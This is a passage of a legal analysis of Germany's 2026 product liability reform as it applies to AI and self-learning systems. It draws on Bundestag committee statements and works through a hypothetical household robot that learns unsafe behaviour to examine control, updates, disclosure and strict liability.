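The insulin app should therefore count as a defective product, and a chatbot sold as a medical adviser is a similar case. Wagner's view is more plausible for a general chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only the European Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, an injured user would be wise to rely on § 823 as well, and to show that the developer negligently failed to prevent harmful answers or warn about them. The information exception matters much less when an AI system acts on its own advice, for example by changing the settings of an insulin pump.

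### Reactions from industry and consumers

*Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) contains written statements collected by the Bundestag's legal affairs committee for a hearing on that date. Julian Kulaga wrote for the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK), which accepted that the law needed modernising but wanted its scope kept as narrow as possible. The DIHK was particularly worried about small firms that build other companies' software into their products. If the software comes from outside the European Union, a victim will probably sue the small German firm first, which then has to recover the money abroad.

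The DIHK added that American courts have largely refused to apply product liability to software, and cited a 2022 decision about online games. However, in May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. A small German firm may still find it difficult to recover its money from an American supplier.

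The DIHK also objected to the bill's treatment of digital manufacturing files, such as templates for 3D printers. Their entry in § 2, unlike the one for software, has no exemption for files shared outside a business. An enthusiast who publishes a free design for a bicycle part might seem liable if the part breaks. Wagner thought an amendment unnecessary because the directive's preamble limits liability to business activity and the courts would read the bill accordingly.

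The Federation of German Industries, BDI (2026), complained that the reform as a whole shifts a balanced system against industry, and called for a narrow interpretation of the new rules. Wagner told the committee that industry should have raised such general complaints in Brussels, because Germany has to implement the directive and may not correct it.

Felix Methmann's statement for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) did not comment on § 2. The vzbv was more concerned about whether victims would find anyone to compensate them. It described a fire that started in a robot vacuum cleaner bought on Amazon and destroyed nearly all of a family's belongings. The family's lawyer could at first reach neither the Chinese seller nor the manufacturer. The vzbv asked the legislature to set up a compensation fund if such cases show a need for one. It also wanted a fund to pay consumers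 whenever a manufacturer successfully relies on the development-risk defence, which it expects companies to raise more often as AI spreads.

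## What the law can and cannot do about systems that keep learning

A learning system that is safe when sold can become dangerous later, even if nobody tampers with it. A hypothetical household robot illustrates how German law deals with this. The robot tidies the family's rooms and the files on their computer, to which it is connected. It learns from its owner's reactions, and the manufacturer regularly sends it updates. Because the owner praises quick, thorough work, the robot gradually moves faster and clears more away. Eighteen months after the sale, it rushes down the hall and knocks over a neighbour's five-year-old daughter, breaking her arm. It also wrecks furniture worth 1,200 euros, and that evening it deletes the family's photographs because it has classified them as clutter.

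### A robot from before the reform

Suppose the robot went on the market in June 2026, so that the accident happens in December 2027 and the 1989 Act applies. The manufacturer will invoke § 1(2) no. 2, which excludes liability if the circumstances indicate that the product did not have the defect when it went on the market. It will argue that in June 2026 the robot moved slowly and asked before deleting anything, and that it picked up its bad habits in this household.

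The girl's lawyers can reply that the defect lies in the design, which from the first day allowed the robot to learn to rush past small children. This is a good argument, since any manufacturer must expect owners to like fast work. But under the airbag judgment the girl still has to show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost. An obvious candidate is a speed limit near people that learning cannot raise. If engineers already knew how to build one, the defect existed in June 2026 and the defence fails.

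The argument does not help the girl if the original design was sound. Suppose the robot had such a limit and a faulty update removed it in March 2027. She would have to argue that the update is itself a product, and it is disputed whether downloaded software counts as one. If the manufacturer failed to send an update that would have corrected the robot, the 1989 Act gives her no claim for that failure.

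The monitoring duty under § 823 fills part of this gap. A manufacturer whose robots send it data can notice problems early. If other families had complained about speeding robots in the autumn of 2027, the manufacturer should at least have warned its customers, and perhaps slowed the robots down remotely. But the girl has to prove a breach of this duty, and she cannot do so if she is the first victim and nothing in the data indicated a danger.

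The owner also recovers more for his furniture under § 823. He receives the full 1,200 euros, compared with 700 euros under the 1989 Act, which leaves him to bear the first 500 euros of the damage. The Bundesregierung told the Bundesrat that this deductible hardly matters in practice because courts regularly apply § 823 anyway. That argument is weaker here because § 823 requires fault, and the manufacturer may well have taken all reasonable care over a robot that later caused damage.

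### The same robot under the new Act

Suppose the robot went on the market in January 2027 and the accident happens in July 2028. Under § 7 no. 3 of the bill, the court must consider how the ability to keep learning affects the robot. According to the Bundesregierung's explanatory notes, it is also relevant whether a product's design allows the product to develop unexpected or dangerous behaviour. The girl's argument about the design therefore has a basis in the statute. But the provision does not make every learning robot defective, and the court still has to decide how safe this one should have been.

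§ 8 makes a bigger difference because it moves the date for judging a product's safety if the manufacturer keeps control after the product goes on the market. The date becomes the day on which that control ends or, if the manufacturer still has control when the accident happens, the date of the accident. A manufacturer has control if it supplies updates or changes the product, agrees to someone else doing so, or is merely able to supply updates. The robot's manufacturer therefore has to meet the safety standards of July 2028.

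The later date also applies to the development-risk defence. If researchers published a way of detecting this kind of learned behaviour in the spring of 2028, the manufacturer can no longer argue that the defect was undiscoverable in January 2027.

The manufacturer also largely loses the defence that the robot was not defective when it left the factory. § 9(2) keeps this defence in principle, and it is enough that the defect was probably absent at that point. But a manufacturer in control cannot use it if the defect results from software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification. The notes expressly mention harm from AI systems that keep learning.

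The bill makes the manufacturer liable if the lack of a necessary update causes harm, but it does not oblige anyone to send updates. For a company with thousands of robots in use, this liability may have much the same effect as an obligation. One member of the Bundestag's legal affairs committee asked whether the liability covered only updates that cybersecurity law prescribes. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), the transcript of the committee's hearing on 13 April, Martin Schmidt-Kessel, a law professor in Bayreuth, answered that the general concept of a defect sets the standard. He said that as long as a manufacturer has control, it must correct an AI system that develops in a dangerous direction.

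If the manufacturer had offered an update that slowed the robot down and the owner never installed it, a court can reduce the owner's compensation for his furniture. It cannot reduce the girl's compensation for that reason, because under § 14(2) a third party's conduct does not lessen what the manufacturer owes the victim.

The owner can now claim the full 1,200 euros under the Act itself. He can also claim the cost of restoring the photographs, even if he never has the work done. But if nobody can restore them, he receives money only if they had an economic value, which family photographs rarely do. Wagner (2026), in *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme*, expects that the loss of private data will not usually lead to substantial claims. The directive would have allowed Germany to compensate people for the sentimental loss, but Wagner thought Germany was right not to, because German law does not do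 so for a destroyed heirloom either.

### When the manufacturer can no longer send updates

Suppose instead that the network carrying the updates shuts down in January 2028, six months before the accident, and that the manufacturer has no other way of reaching the robot. The manufacturer's control ends on that day. If the robot was already too fast by then, the manufacturer is still liable. If the dangerous behaviour developed only in the spring, the manufacturer can argue that it could no longer do anything about it.

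The bill does not make entirely clear whether this argument succeeds, because § 9(2) removes the defence where "a case of § 8(2)" exists without specifying whether control must have lasted until the defect arose. The Bundesrat objected that the directive requires the cause of the defect itself to be within the manufacturer's control, and wanted the bill to state this. The Bundesregierung considered this unnecessary because the reference to § 8(2) already included control. On that reading, the manufacturer regains its defence for anything the robot learns after the network shuts down.

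The girl would then have to base her claim on the robot's design. She could argue that a robot should stop learning, or return to its factory settings, once nobody can correct it any more. This is a strong argument under § 7 no. 3, and it should discourage manufacturers from selling learning machines without an update function just to avoid control. A company also cannot end its control simply by announcing that it will send no more updates, because § 8 depends on what the company is able to do.

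Because so much now depends on control, its definition has drawn criticism. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who drafted a reform proposal of her own, calls it one of the directive's weak points in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) and doubts that the bill can rely on it so heavily. She also questions whether § 8 of the bill complies with the directive. The directive treats the date as only one of many circumstances that bear on whether a product is defective, while the bill lays down a fixed date, which could slightly change who has to prove what. Schmidt-Kessel disagreed at the Bundestag hearing and thought the provision compatible.

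### Learning as a substantial modification

Under § 5, a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Product safety law sets the test for what is substantial. Where it provides no test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not provide for, and also creates a new danger, changes the nature of the danger or increases the risk. The Bundesregierung's notes apply this rule to continuous learning as well as to updates.

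The robot's new speed certainly increases the risk, so whether it is a substantial modification depends on what the manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment. If the manufacturer foresaw that robots would speed up, the change is not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer can then hardly call the danger undiscoverable. If it did not, the robot may have become a new product while in use. If so, the manufacturer remains liable as long as it has control, and a new ten-year period for claims begins.

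This could even help the family whose robot dates from June 2026, because on the reasoning in the notes, learning can bring an older product under the new Act, just as an update can. But if a robot gets a little faster every week, there is no obvious day on which it becomes a new product. A court would have to choose a day, and that choice could decide which Act applies.

The owner does not become a manufacturer by training his robot with praise, since § 5 is aimed at people who put modified products on the market or into service in the course of business. But a hotel that trains the robot to carry boiling soup through a crowded dining room, without the manufacturer's agreement, may be liable as the manufacturer of the modified robot.

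### Proving what the robot learned

All of this depends on the girl being able to find out what went wrong. Her parents, who are suing on her behalf, saw the robot hit her but have not seen its movement logs, its update history or the reports from other households.

§ 19 of the bill allows claimants to ask the court to order disclosure once they have sued. They must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. According to the Bundesregierung's notes, a coherent account and concrete signs that the claim may be justified will usually be enough. The manufacturer must then hand over relevant evidence in its possession, even if it first has to compile a document from its data. The court can also order it to present complicated material in a form that is easy to understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

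If the manufacturer disobeys the order, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. The notes give the example of a bursting glass bottle. A robot charging at a child might also qualify, unless the manufacturer can plausibly say that the child ran into its path. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

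Under § 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, whereas under § 20, a breach of safety law only creates a presumption of defect. Wagner points out that the two provisions contradict each other, but he would leave the problem to the European Court of Justice because it comes from the directive.

The most important provision for machine learning is § 20(3). German judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true, and probability is not enough. Suppose an expert reads the disclosed logs and thinks it 60 per cent likely that the robot's learned behaviour caused the accident and 40 per cent likely that the girl stumbled. Under the ordinary standard, the girl would lose. Under § 20(3), she need only show that a defect, the causal link or both are likely, if proving them is excessively difficult despite disclosure. She has to explain the difficulty but need not prove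 it. According to the notes, the rule may apply to machine learning.

None of this helps the family with the older robot unless the robot has become a new product. Wagner notes that disclosure under § 19 apparently does not extend to claims under § 823 either. He calls it absurd that victims of some wrongs have a right to disclosure while people with the most serious injuries may not, and he wants the same rules for all civil cases.

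### Liability for complexity?

Rupert Bellinghausen, who represented the German Bar Association at the Bundestag hearing and acts only for companies in product liability cases, fears that § 20(3) could become "liability for complexity". If courts accept a low probability, he argued, manufacturers would in effect pay for a mere suspicion of a defect, and insurance premiums and prices would rise. He also warned that companies could settle weak claims before a judge has examined them. But he accepted that claimants need easier proof in cases involving software and AI, because consumers cannot look inside these products.

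His concern is reasonable, but the provision addresses much of it. A claimant who shows only that a robot is complicated will lose. The manufacturer can also rebut a presumption about its own robot far more easily than a family can establish one. The main uncertainty is what probability counts as "likely", since the bill does not give a figure.

Kulaga, speaking for the DIHK, was more worried about trade secrets. He told the committee that outsiders can finance collective actions in Germany without much transparency, so a competitor might secretly fund a lawsuit to see a company's source code. The court can fine a claimant who misuses a secret up to 100,000 euros, which is little if the secret is worth millions. He called for a procedure in which only the court or a neutral expert sees such material, and cited Austria and France as examples.

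Methmann replied for the vzbv that the bill provides for targeted disclosure, which has little in common with the sweeping American kind. On secrecy, however, Wagner agreed with Kulaga and considers a closed procedure urgently necessary. It would limit the victim's right to be heard, but it would also help her enforce her claim. The bill instead requires that at least one person from each side, along with the lawyers, have access to the secret material. Adding a closed procedure would answer industry's strongest objection without making it harder for the girl to win.

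### Harm without a defect

The manufacturer owes the girl nothing under the new Act or § 823 if the robot misjudged her movements despite the best speed limit available, proper warnings and every useful update. The same applies to any unavoidable danger that a product's benefits justify.

She could claim against the robot's owner, but he is liable under § 823 of the Civil Code only if he was negligent, for instance because he ignored a warning about small children. The same applies to a hotel or care home that uses such a robot without becoming its manufacturer. If the owner's pet dog had knocked her over, he would have had to pay under § 833 even if he had done nothing wrong. If a self-driving car had hit her, the car's keeper would generally have been liable under the Road Traffic Act, with compulsory insurance to cover the claim. The German federal government expects motor insurers to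 keep paying victims and then recover the money from the carmaker if the car was defective.

Hazard-based strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) makes anyone who runs a dangerous thing or activity pay for the harm it causes, even without fault or a defect. Herbert Zech, a law professor in Berlin, recommended it for the manufacturers and operators of autonomous digital systems in his 2020 report for the German Jurists' Forum, a congress that debates law reform. He argued that negligence works poorly for new technology because nobody yet knows what care it requires. If manufacturers and operators must pay for every accident, they have a reason to find out, and to leave a system switched off if its risks outweigh its benefits. For harm that nobody can attribute to a particular company, he considered a form of accident insurance in the longer term.

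The main difficulty with strict liability is deciding which systems are dangerous enough to justify it. A heavy robot in a crowded shop poses a danger similar to a car's, while a program that sorts holiday photographs does not, though both may learn. Strict liability could also discourage safer technology. If a nurse drops a patient, the care home is normally liable only if somebody was careless. If the home had to pay for every fall caused by a lifting robot, it might keep using the nurse even though the robot drops fewer people.

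Operators may also be the wrong people to hold liable. Wagner argued in *Robot Liability* that control over autonomous systems passes from users to manufacturers, who determine how the systems behave. This is convincing for the family, which can do little more than switch its robot off, but less so for a company that decides where 200 robots work, how many people are around them and whether anyone supervises them.

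In 2026, neither professor asked the committee for hazard-based liability. Wendehorst suggested that Germany could amend its fault-based law to include liability for breaching product safety and market surveillance rules, as the European Law Institute had proposed for the whole EU. She warned that the courts will otherwise develop such liability themselves, and that new duties such as those in the AI Act will make the result hard to predict. Her proposal would give companies more certainty, but it would not help the girl if everyone had followed the rules.

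EU law does not seem to prevent Germany from going further, at least for operators. The directive fully harmonises liability for defective products but leaves room for claims on other grounds. The Bundesregierung's notes give the example of operators of genetic engineering facilities, who are liable for harm caused by modified organisms even without a defect. The most defensible extension would cover only businesses that use heavy mobile robots among the public, and would require them to insure. The comparison between private robot owners and dog owners is imperfect because a manufacturer can update a robot.

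### The next European review

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, alongside the new product liability rules. It would have given victims access to evidence and certain presumptions of causation in fault-based claims. It would have helped the girl most in a claim against a careless business operator, but it would not have introduced liability without fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and Wagner thinks it was right to do so.

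The Commission must evaluate the new product liability directive by 9 December 2030. The Bundesrat asked the federal government to press for corrections in Brussels as soon as problems appear, without waiting for the evaluation. The government promised to watch developments and, if necessary, seek reforms at European level. Under § 22 of the bill, appeal courts must publish their final judgments on the new Act, so there should be some evidence to study. Little of it may concern learning systems, because a case over an accident in July 2028 could easily still be under appeal in 2030.
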